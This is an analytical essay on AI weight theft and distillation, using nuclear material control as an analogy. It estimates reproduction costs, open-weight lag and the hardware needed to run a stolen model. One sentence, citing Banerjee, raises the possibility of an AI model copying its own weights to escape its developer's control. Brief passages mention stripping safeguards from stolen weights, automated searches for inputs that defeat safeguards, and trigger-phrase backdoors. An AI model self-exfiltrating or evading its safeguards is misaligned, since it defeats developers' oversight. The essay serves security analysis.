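In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of violating its terms of service by distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude and says the company traced each campaign to a particular developer with high confidence.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
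|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers for RL, and uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding as an independent agent, and coordinating tools |

These are one company's allegations about its competitors, and Anthropic has an interest in how people understand them. It supports American controls on chip exports, and it argues that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models. If so, their success would be weaker evidence that they can do without the best chips. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips.

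Distillation from 16 million exchanges can't have replaced pretraining. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, which is only a guess, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro. Exchanges ten times as long would still amount to only about 1%. But distillation on this scale could have helped a good deal with post-training, where a relatively small number of well-chosen examples can change how a model works through a problem.

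The case looks weaker for DeepSeek. Its 150,000 exchanges were less than a hundredth of the total, and showing how much they helped would take a careful experiment comparing a model trained on Claude's answers with one trained without them. MiniMax's alleged campaign was nearly ninety times larger. Anthropic says it noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. If this is right, MiniMax thought the newer model was worth changing its plans for.

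### What the student still depends on

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's responses to the prompts the developer chose. If none of them ask about chemistry, the student learns little chemistry from it. Finished answers may also omit much of the reasoning behind them, which would explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to Anthropic, both tried to get Claude's reasoning in writing. A small student may lack the capacity to store everything a large teacher has learned. Anthropic also thinks safety training is unlikely to carry over, so a distilled model may help with requests its teacher would refuse.

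The student's developer also doesn't learn from distillation how to train a better teacher. The developer can still use RL to make the student better than the teacher, but that takes more compute.

The number of operations in a student's final training run therefore understates the work behind it, because someone also had to train the teacher and run it to produce the answers. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation of algorithmic progress because such models would look more efficient than they are. A company that can distil someone else's model benefits from that model's expensive training, much as a company with stolen weights does, but it gets only part of the results and has to do some training itself.

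A state can't enrich its own uranium by studying samples of another state's. For models, the premise about copying should also cover outputs, because a developer can avoid much of the training either by copying another developer's weights or by learning from its model's outputs. In both cases, someone must already have trained the first model.

While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can look for suspicious patterns of use, close accounts and limit what customers see. A leak removes those controls. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can prompt the model as often as they like and read its full output probabilities, so leaked weights are also more useful than the paid service for training another model.

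## What it costs to reproduce a model later

How much sooner a leak gives its recipients access to a model depends on when they could otherwise have obtained an equally capable one, by training it themselves or downloading it from another developer who had published it.

### GPT-2: from $43,000 to about $40

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared misuse. Six months later, in August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent master's graduates of Brown University, published a replication trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried. OpenAI released its own weights in November.

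Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, later took up reproducing GPT-2 cheaply as a hobby. Willison (2026) quotes his estimate that the original training run cost about $43,000, based on OpenAI using 32 of Google's TPU v3 units for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. Karpathy's program, *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), trains a small chatbot from scratch on one rented machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. To count as a reproduction, the model has to beat GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, which combines the results of 22 standard tests.

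The first version needed about 12 hours to do slightly better than GPT-2, according to Willison's *nanochat*. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a run of 1.65 hours in March 2026. At $24 an hour in rent, the cost fell from about $288 to about $40.

| Date | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 12 hours | $288 |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
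| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours | $40 |

Karpathy calculated in January that the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. The March record raises the yearly rate to nearly 2.7-fold. The cost fell much faster than that in the last few months, and since the chips and their rental price stayed the same, all of the saving came from better methods. The recent fall was so fast partly because the first version was not yet tuned for speed. Switching training datasets cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02.

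A more extreme series of records comes from the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which programmers compete to match the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on the same kind of machine. Models are judged by their loss on ordinary web text. The record was 45 minutes in May 2024 and had fallen to 39.9 seconds before *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds. At $24 an hour, the cost fell from $18 to less than five cents.

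Brunborg did it by building a table of which words follow each short sequence of words in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear only a few times in those 37 billion tokens. Without hints, a model's loss on such passages is 3.4 to 4.6, so it typically gives the correct next token a probability of 1–3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, or a probability of 83–97%, because the model is largely looking the passages up. Most of the improvement comes from more common phrases, but the model may be looking those up too. Someone who wanted GPT-2's ability to continue a new piece of writing would probably get much less from this method than the record suggests. CORE is a better test because it includes 22 different tasks,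 though they still cover only part of what people use a language model for.

### GPT-3: more than two years

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights. OpenAI sold access to the model but never published the weights. In May 2022, Meta gave researchers the weights of OPT-175B, a model of the same size that it described as comparable to GPT-3. The public first got a model of this kind that July, more than two years after GPT-3 was announced, when BigScience, an international research collaboration, released BLOOM for anyone to download.

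EleutherAI, a volunteer group, had been trying to replicate GPT-3 since December 2020. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. A researcher who compared nine GPT-3-like models estimated what had delayed the two replications, but all the figures are informed guesses with wide ranges.

| What would have helped | GPT-NeoX-20B | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
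| OpenAI's training code | 2 months sooner (1 to 6) | 2 weeks sooner (1 to 6) |
| A large enough dataset, and code to process it | 4 weeks sooner (1 to 10) | No estimate |

EleutherAI worked on the model for about 14 months. The missing code accounts for roughly two of those months and the missing data for about one. The researcher did not estimate how much time was lost to limited compute or skill, but thought that limited access to compute and talent held back the training of new models more than a lack of other people's weights did. The difference between the two columns gives some idea of how much skill matters. Meta had more engineers, with more experience, and could write its own training code quickly. Most of EleutherAI's contributors also worked far less than full-time, so they did much less work in 14 months than a full-time team would have.

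Meta's logbook for OPT-175B covers only about 11 weeks, so most of the two-year delay must have passed before the project began. This suggests that, for a company of Meta's size, the delay came more from deciding to train and share such a model than from the difficulty of making one.

OpenAI published GPT-3's settings, such as the size of each layer and how far each training step moved the weights. Knowing them saved an estimated 8% (range 1% to 20%) of the compute cost of a replication, or about $440,000, which implies a total of around $5.5 million. EleutherAI based its own settings on GPT-3's because it could not afford to search for better ones.

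### GPT-4: one-fourteenth of the cost

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after a training run that reportedly cost $78 million. DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 21 months later, in December 2024. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 and the original GPT-4 scores 126, but their margins of error overlap.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed, that is $5.6 million, a fourteenth of GPT-4's reported cost, which means the cost fell 4.4-fold a year between the two models. At the $3 an hour that Karpathy allows for a somewhat better chip, it fell 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, so methods alone reduced the computation needed about 2.8-fold a year, or a little more if DeepSeek-V3 is the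 better model. The DeepSeek-V3 figures cover only the final run, not DeepSeek's earlier experiments or the training of its R1 models.

### A rule for later costs

If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by the same factor every year, then

C(t) = C₀ / (a · h)^t

C₀ is the cost of the training run today, and C(t) is the cost of matching its result *t* years later. Better methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of *a* each year, where *a* is about 3 by the older estimate for language models and 6 by the more recent one. Computation per dollar grows by a factor of *h* each year.

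A reasonable long-run figure for *h* is 1.3, because the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has improved by roughly 30% a year. We can check this against a run from September 2026. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes training a model with 3.8 billion weights on 65 billion tokens as an evening project, finishing on eight rented Nvidia B200 chips. By the 6ND rule, the run took about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, close to the roughly 2 × 10^21 that OpenAI used for GPT-2. OpenAI's run cost 43 times as much, and Vergnes's model has a far higher CORE score, 0.384.

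A dollar paid for about 4.7 × 10^16 training operations in OpenAI's run and 1.5 × 10^18 in Vergnes's, a 32-fold gain in seven and a half years, or nearly 1.6-fold a year. This rate is higher than 1.3 partly because it includes everything that makes an operation cheaper, such as software that keeps chips busier. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that such software improvements contributed only about 1.1-fold to the NanoGPT Speedrun between 2024 and 2026, but the competition started from highly optimised software, and the gains before 2024 may have been much larger. OpenAI's cost is also an estimate from list prices. Over short periods *h* can be 1 or lower, since rents depend on demand. In Karpathy's figures, an H100 machine cost the same in March 2026 as in October.

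With *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.3, costs fall 3.9-fold a year. A $100 million run would cost $26 million to match after one year, $6.6 million after two and $1.7 million after three. With this yearly factor, the earlier formula for how long a developer with B dollars has to wait becomes

t = ln(C₀ / B) / ln(a · h)

For $1 million, this gives ln(100) / ln(3.9), or about 3.4 years. If *a* is 6, it gives about 2.2 years. The table also includes the rate Karpathy found for GPT-2.

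| Fall in cost per year | Basis | Years to $10 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Karpathy's GPT-2 runs, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 3.9-fold | a = 3, h = 1.3 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 7.8-fold | a = 6, h = 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

*h* makes little difference. Raising it from 1.3 to 1.6 shortens the 3.4 years to 2.9 and the 2.2 years to 2.0. Most of the uncertainty is in *a*. The GPT-4 comparison gives a total of 3.5- to 4.4-fold a year, which fits the middle row best.

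The last column is probably too optimistic in every row. A $10,000 run is small, and methods have improved more slowly for small runs. The GPT-2 figures are consistent with this. Karpathy's reproduction took around 4 × 10^19 operations, a fiftieth of the original number, so methods improved by only about 1.75-fold a year. The rest of the fall in cost came from cheaper operations.

### Costs outside the rule

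The rule gives the price of one successful run by someone who already has the data, the staff and the latest methods. Some of what it omits multiplies the cost. If a group needs three attempts before a run works, it pays three times as much, and because costs are falling, it can also think of this as a longer wait. Multiplying the cost by *k* adds

ln(k) / ln(a · h)

years. Three attempts add about ten months when costs fall 3.9-fold a year. A group that had to repeat all of a leading company's experiments might spend ten times the price of the final run, which adds 1.7 years. These delays are tolerable for a patient buyer, and they don't grow with the size of the original bill.

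Other costs, such as engineers and data, don't fall with the price of computing. Suppose, for illustration, that a project needs $1 million for these whatever the year. If the computing for a run cost $100 million at first and $1 million 3.4 years later, the total would then be $2 million, and it would never fall below $1 million. The actual cost of engineers and data varies widely. EleutherAI put together its main dataset, The Pile, without any funding, but a company that needs expert-written examples for post-training has to pay the experts.

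Unpaid labour is easy to overlook. Karpathy's $40 doesn't include the work of the NanoGPT Speedrun competitors, from whom he borrowed many ideas. By March 2026, 36 people had set 77 records in the competition, and nobody knows how many attempts failed. Anyone can use their published methods for free, but a group trying to match a closed model may have to find equivalent methods itself. Some of this labour may be getting cheaper. The latest nanochat records are labelled "autoresearch", which suggests that a program did part of the searching.

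Some gains do not carry over to the capability in question. A method that halves the cost of training a model to predict web text may not lower the cost of training one to design a molecule or break into a network. Those abilities may depend on scarce data or on reinforcement learning with tasks that few people can write. Nobody can work out *a* for such an ability from an average over general tests.

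Even general tests can make a reproduction look better than it is. *How far behind are open models* compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions, perhaps because developers had tuned them more closely to the public tests.

### How far behind open-weight models are now

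Most people who want a capable model will never train one, so the date that matters to them is when they can download it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

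Averaging over a longer period removes some of that fluctuation. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher, which is the more natural meaning of catching up. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

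The gap looks a little longer for cyber attacks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks that they had to break into step by step. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four months for the short tasks and just under seven for the networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in October. Models small enough to run on a gaming computer lag further behind, but in 2025 Epoch AI found that they matched frontier performance within a year.

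It's hard to tell whether open-weight models are catching up. AISI put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by AISI's tests it has narrowed. By Epoch AI's general measure it has widened, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a person would need. It finds that open models lag by 4.4 months, but that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though trends in AI seldom stay that regular.

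These lags are far shorter than the two to three and a half years it takes for the cost of a $100 million training run to fall to $1 million, so a small group can nearly always download an equally good model long before it could afford to train one. If companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai stopped giving away models that cost them millions to train, the group would have to wait years instead of months, and a leak would matter several times as much.

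Protecting a model's weights can be useful even if it delays others by only a few months. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyber attacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Within five months Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind and which anyone can download. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and are describing a competitor's product, but the dates are not in dispute. If the Mythos weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the model while most of those flaws were still unknown to the people who could fix them.

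All these lags start from the day a closed model became public. Its developer had the weights earlier, so a thief who took them before release would gain more time than the published lag.

### The same capability or the same weights

None of these reproductions recreated the original file. Karpathy's model beats GPT-2 on CORE, but its weights are entirely different, and it probably answers most questions differently.

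Recreating a particular weights file would require repeating every input and operation exactly, and developers seldom publish enough information to begin. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of the training data. Exceptions outside that group include a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code together.

Even someone who has everything else needed to reproduce a model may not get identical weights, because computers round their results, so the order of a sum can change the answer. If a machine kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 would round to 100, and so would adding another 0.4. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips in a large cluster may add their results in a different order each time, unless engineers prevent it, and the differences grow over a long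 training run. Karpathy notes that nanochat gives nearly identical results on one chip and on eight, which is good enough for practical purposes, but the weight files would not match.

Most of the danger comes from what a model can do. An attacker can break into a network with any developer's model that is able to find a way in, so a defender has to prepare for all such models. Guarding one developer's weights therefore protects against a capability only until another developer builds a model that has it and gives that model away. Enriched uranium is similarly interchangeable, since one kilogram at 90% is as useful to a bomb-maker as another.

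But unlike uranium, a weights file can hold private information. Models memorise some of their training text, usually passages that occur many times and only rarely those that occur once. If a company trained a model on customers' messages or its own source code, someone with the weights can try to extract that text as many times as they like. A rival's model with the same abilities would not contain it.

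Flaws are also specific to a model, at least in part. With the weights, an attacker can search automatically for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, then use them against the developer's paid service, which runs the same file. A separately trained model may share only some of these weaknesses. It may also lack a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training that appears only in response to a secret phrase. Investigators who want to know why a model did something harmful need that same model, as do users who have built a product around its particular behaviour. AISI lists as a benefit of open weights that the provider can't change or withdraw the model afterwards.

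Stealing a model's weights can still do harm after its capabilities become cheap to reproduce. Reproducing GPT-2's abilities now costs about $40, but if OpenAI had trained it on private letters, the original file would be as sensitive as it was in 2019.

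## What someone can do with the weights alone

A weights file is only part of a working system, just as weapons-grade uranium is only part of a bomb. To use the file, someone also needs a description of the model's architecture, software to run the model, chips, electricity, tools that let it act, and some skill.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a useful example because it is one of the largest open-weight models and several companies have published what it takes to run it. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, the model has a mixture-of-experts design that uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token.

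### Architecture and software

A thief might get only a model's weights, but a public release normally includes more. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, a full description of the architecture, enough code to run the model, and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered tokens that the model takes as input.

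Even then, someone could learn a good deal about the model's design from the names and sizes of the tables that store its weights. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and represents each one by 7,168 numbers, so the file contains a table with those dimensions. Someone could work out the number of layers and experts in the same way. But they couldn't tell from the sizes that K3 uses only 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or which activation function it has (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its result). The tables usually have descriptive names.

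In the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant suggested that a thief without the architecture could try the standard activation functions in turn and keep whichever did best on tests. This could work for a conventional design, but a model with many unusual features has too many possible combinations to try. Another participant guessed that working out the architecture could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new ideas the thief had to reinvent. In practice, a thief who can reach the weights can probably take some of the code too, and then the architecture is not too hard to work out.

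Software is a smaller problem for published models. vLLM, a free program for running language models, supported K3 on the day Moonshot released the weights. This took preparation because most of K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far, whereas a standard transformer stores something for every token. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (vLLM, 2026) describes how vLLM's developers had to redesign the way the program reuses earlier work when requests begin with the same text. Moonshot worked with developers of such software before the release. People who stole an unfamiliar model would have to write or steal this software too, though a small group could put up with a slow version.

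### Chips for one copy

The memory a model's weights take up depends on how precisely the file stores each one:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot published it mostly at 4 bits, and the file is about 1.56 terabytes, partly because some weights have higher precision. K3 uses less than 4% of its weights for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so all the weights have to be in fast memory for the model to run at a reasonable speed.

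Eight Nvidia B300 chips, which fit in one machine, have 2,304 gigabytes of memory in total. According to Spheron, a company that rents out chips, this leaves about 743 gigabytes for the text the model is working on after the weights are loaded. Eight B200s, the previous version, have 25 gigabytes too little memory to hold the weights. The table combines figures from vLLM with one of Nvidia's recommended set-ups and a compressed version of the model, QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*.

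| Chip | Bits per weight (experts) | Chips for one copy of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 4 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 4 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200, an older chip | 4 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2.5 | 8 |

Compression of this kind usually costs some accuracy, but it lets people run K3 on a single machine from an earlier generation.

In November 2026, Spheron charged $53.92 an hour for eight B300s, or about $1,300 a day. This was a spot price, so the supplier could take the machine back at short notice. Many small companies and some criminal groups could afford that price.

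Someone who wants to run only one copy of K3 can manage with eight chips, but other estimates are much higher because they assume more. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026), a Chinese article, prices a 64-chip system at over 17 million yuan, or roughly $2.4 million. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips because K3 runs more efficiently on a large group of closely connected chips. That recommendation makes sense for a business with many customers.

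According to the same article, 64 chips draw nearly 45 kilowatts, or about 700 watts each. Eight would draw less than 6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles. B300s use more power per chip, and cooling adds to the total, but electricity is not a serious obstacle to running one copy.

### Chips for ten thousand copies

One loaded copy can answer many requests at once. When OpenZeka, a technology company, sent 64 short requests at a time to K3 on a machine with eight B300s, the machine produced roughly 1,800 tokens a second in total, or about 28 per request. At that total rate, it would write about 156 million tokens a day, or some 117 million words.

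| Loaded copies | B300 chips | Short requests at once | Tokens per day | Rent per day at Spheron's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 64 | 156 million | $1,300 |
| 100 | 800 | 6,400 | 16 billion | $129,000 |
| 10,000 | 80,000 | 640,000 | 1.6 trillion | $12.9 million |

The output figures are rough. Longer requests use more memory, so a machine can handle fewer at once, while better-tuned systems can produce far more. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip on programming work, though that may include input tokens as well as output tokens. The number of chips needed to load each copy is more certain. The 80,000 chips in the last row would draw 56 megawatts even at 700 watts each, and a supplier probably couldn't provide that many at the spot price.

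A small group with one copy gets answers as good as anyone else's and more text than its members could ever read. That is plenty for planning a single attack, but not for work that has to cover millions of people. A government that wanted a 100-word report every day on each of 100 million citizens would need about 86 copies, running on nearly 700 chips, just to write the reports. Reading the citizens' messages would take more computation. A state could easily buy that many chips, but few private groups could.

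In July 2026 the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that Moonshot, K3's developer, had stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power. Moonshot already had the weights, the software and the staff, and a rival that stole the weights would have faced the same limit. This supports Sastry and colleagues' emphasis on chips, at least for large-scale use, but controls on chips would do much less to stop someone who needs only eight chips.

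### Tools and skill

By itself, a language model only turns input into output. To do things on a computer, it needs an agent framework, a program that carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results. Moonshot recommends its own framework, Kimi Code, but the choice seems to make little difference. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with a public alternative. Access to tools made a larger difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where K3 scored 43.5% without tools and 56.0% with them.

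Running a published model takes modest skill. vLLM's instructions for starting K3 are essentially one long command, although at release it worked only with prebuilt software packages because of complicated dependencies. An engineer would find an unfamiliar stolen model much harder to run.

How much skill the user needs after that depends on the task. A model with the right tools can carry out most of a cyber attack itself. If it explains a laboratory procedure, a person still has to carry it out, which requires the practical knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found so important in biological weapons programmes. A weights file can therefore be close to a finished cyber weapon, but for a biological weapon it can be as incomplete as enriched uranium without a bomb-maker.

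### When each answer takes more computation

Models often do better on hard problems if they write out more reasoning first, or make many attempts and choose the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what happens if developers rely increasingly on this extra inference instead of larger training runs. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses a rule of thumb that counts in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

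effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

One rule of thumb is that ten times the inference compute improves a model about as much as five times the pretraining compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. The rule has limits because many techniques stop helping after a certain point.

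Ord then imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the computation for each answer grows a hundredfold. The thief would save only the price of a GPT-4-sized training run, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for every answer. At close to the scale of a leading AI company, running the model would cost far more than training it did. The higher running cost would also make open-weight models less useful, and less dangerous, because a given number of chips could run only a hundredth as many copies.

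This matters much more to some thieves than to others. At OpenZeka's rate, a machine running K3 could do about 15,600 tasks a day if each took 10,000 tokens, but only 156 if each took a million, which would be too few for a business or a surveillance programme. Someone who needs one very good answer could still afford it, because a million-token task would cost about $8 at Spheron's price, or about $80 if long requests made the machine ten times slower. Ord also notes that extra inference helps most with long tasks and with those whose solutions a computer can check, such as programming. Finding a flaw in software is often both long and checkable.

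Developers can also use the extra inference during training, so that the result ends up in the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network quickly evaluated each position, and a search that ran the network thousands of times found a better move. Training then adjusted the network to predict those moves, and the process repeated. A model trained this way learns to do quickly what used to take a long search, and anyone who steals it gets the benefit without running that search.

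Both things seem to have happened since Ord wrote. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate inference, says that extra inference sometimes costs about as much as a small training run. Training compute has also grown fairly slowly, judging by Kaplan's figures for Claude, but better training methods have helped make models far more capable than GPT-4. Stolen weights have therefore become more valuable, contrary to what Ord's first scenario suggests.

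### Motives for theft

What thieves need besides the weights depends on what they want. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post that Banerjee describes as hastily written, lists several possible motives. Making money is one of the less convincing ones. A thief who sold access to a stolen model would compete with its developer, which has more chips and lower costs per customer and could respond by releasing a better model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they are worth that much when open-weight models are only a few months behind.

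The thief would also learn little about how to train the next model. Banerjee writes that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", so a thief who wants the training methods has to steal them separately. However, if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief might get trade secrets by prompting it. A commenter on the post doubted that current models were trained on such documents.

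Banerjee sees more value in stealing a model before its release. If a company has a model that makes its AI research five times faster, a country that is behind could steal the model and catch up much more easily. The country would need a great many chips to run enough copies and to carry out the experiments they generate.

Thieves with other motives need very little hardware. Some might want help with terrorism or weapons development, and anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards. An activist might publish a stolen model on principle, which requires no chips. A state would probably avoid publishing one, because the developer could recognise its own model, for instance by training it to give a particular response to a secret phrase. Banerjee also includes the possibility of an AI model copying its own weights to another computer to escape its developer's control. The model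 would then need hardware to run on.

### Adapting a model

People who have the weights can also train the model further for their own purposes. By the 6ND rule, the number of operations is proportional to the number of tokens, so

extra training ÷ original pretraining = new tokens ÷ original tokens

DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Training it on another 100 million would take about 2.9 × 10^19 operations, one 330,000th as many as the pretraining and fewer than Karpathy used in his $40 reproduction of GPT-2. It would cost more than $40, because a model this large has to be spread over many chips and needs more memory for training than for running. Engineers often reduce the memory needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones.

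A small amount of training like this can teach a model a company's house style or a specialised task, but making the model substantially more capable usually takes much more. Mistral trained its Large 4 model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). The company then raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores with three more weeks of training, as *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports. If Mistral used all its chips throughout, the extra training took about a third as much computing as the original training, but it may have used far fewer chips.

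Moonshot made a larger change to K3 to produce K3.1 Pro. It replaced some of the model's layers and put it through large-scale reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they work for real users, K3.1 Pro scored 5.1% above the average model, compared with 0.9% for K3. Cursor's Composer 2.5 also needed extensive further training, more than had gone into the Kimi weights it started from. Together, the two cases suggest that adapting a model takes little training only when the original already has most of the ability the user wants.

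### How weights and uranium age

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a stockpile loses almost nothing in storage, but using it in a bomb or a reactor destroys it. Running a model doesn't wear out its weights, so the quality of its answers is the same after a billion uses as on the first day.

A weights file doesn't get worse with time, but its rank falls as better models are released. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced K3 and placed it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance. *K2-Horizon*, a technical report from November 2026, includes a test of how many problems models can find in research papers. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4%, K3 found 48.8%, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model about a quarter of K3's size, found 51.5%. A company choosing a model in November therefore had better options than K3.

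Old weights can also become easier to use. For K3, the software company Inferact trained a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead, which K3 then checks all at once. In vLLM's tests on 16 chips, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. Compressed versions and cheaper chips will probably make K3 available to more people even as its rank falls.

Highly enriched uranium keeps its strategic value for decades. Whether weights do depends on the kind of harm, since Toner distinguishes harms that need a fixed level of ability from those that need a lead over someone else. The table is a rough guide, and the numbers of copies are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

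| Use of the weights | Level of ability needed | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Helping an amateur make a biological weapon | A fixed level | One |
| Breaking into well-defended networks | Above the defenders' level | One or a few |
| Monitoring a whole population | A fixed level, probably modest | Hundreds or more |
| Overtaking other countries in AI research | Close to or above the rivals' level | Thousands |

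Absolute ability matters most for biological weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance, somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed around 30 million people. Since 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000, the estimate requires either a chance nearer 0.3% or deadlier pandemics. The essay stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

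Even so, the essay advises people who worry most about losing control of AI not to campaign against such releases. It argues that open weights help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, which probably prevents more deaths than the releases cause. It predicts that open weights will become harmful overall once models can make AI research about 1.5 times faster or can survive and spread on their own. A reader objected that a country such as North Korea, which probably couldn't train a frontier model, might still be able to adapt one for dangerous purposes.

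A model that poses a biological danger doesn't become safer just because newer models exist, so its developer has reason to guard it long after customers have moved on. An old model does become less useful for cyber attacks as defenders use newer models to fix the flaws it can find, although systems that nobody updates stay exposed.

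## Whether copies of weights can be contained

A developer that wants to guard a dangerous model for years has to know where every copy is. Operators of nuclear plants routinely measure their stock of enriched uranium to check that none has gone missing, but this kind of check does not work for a file, because copying it leaves the original intact. The developer has the best chance of controlling the model before anyone has taken a copy.

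### Counting a substance and counting a file

Nuclear material accountancy is a form of stocktaking. The operator of a plant measures the uranium that enters and leaves, and from time to time measures everything inside. The records should then balance:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

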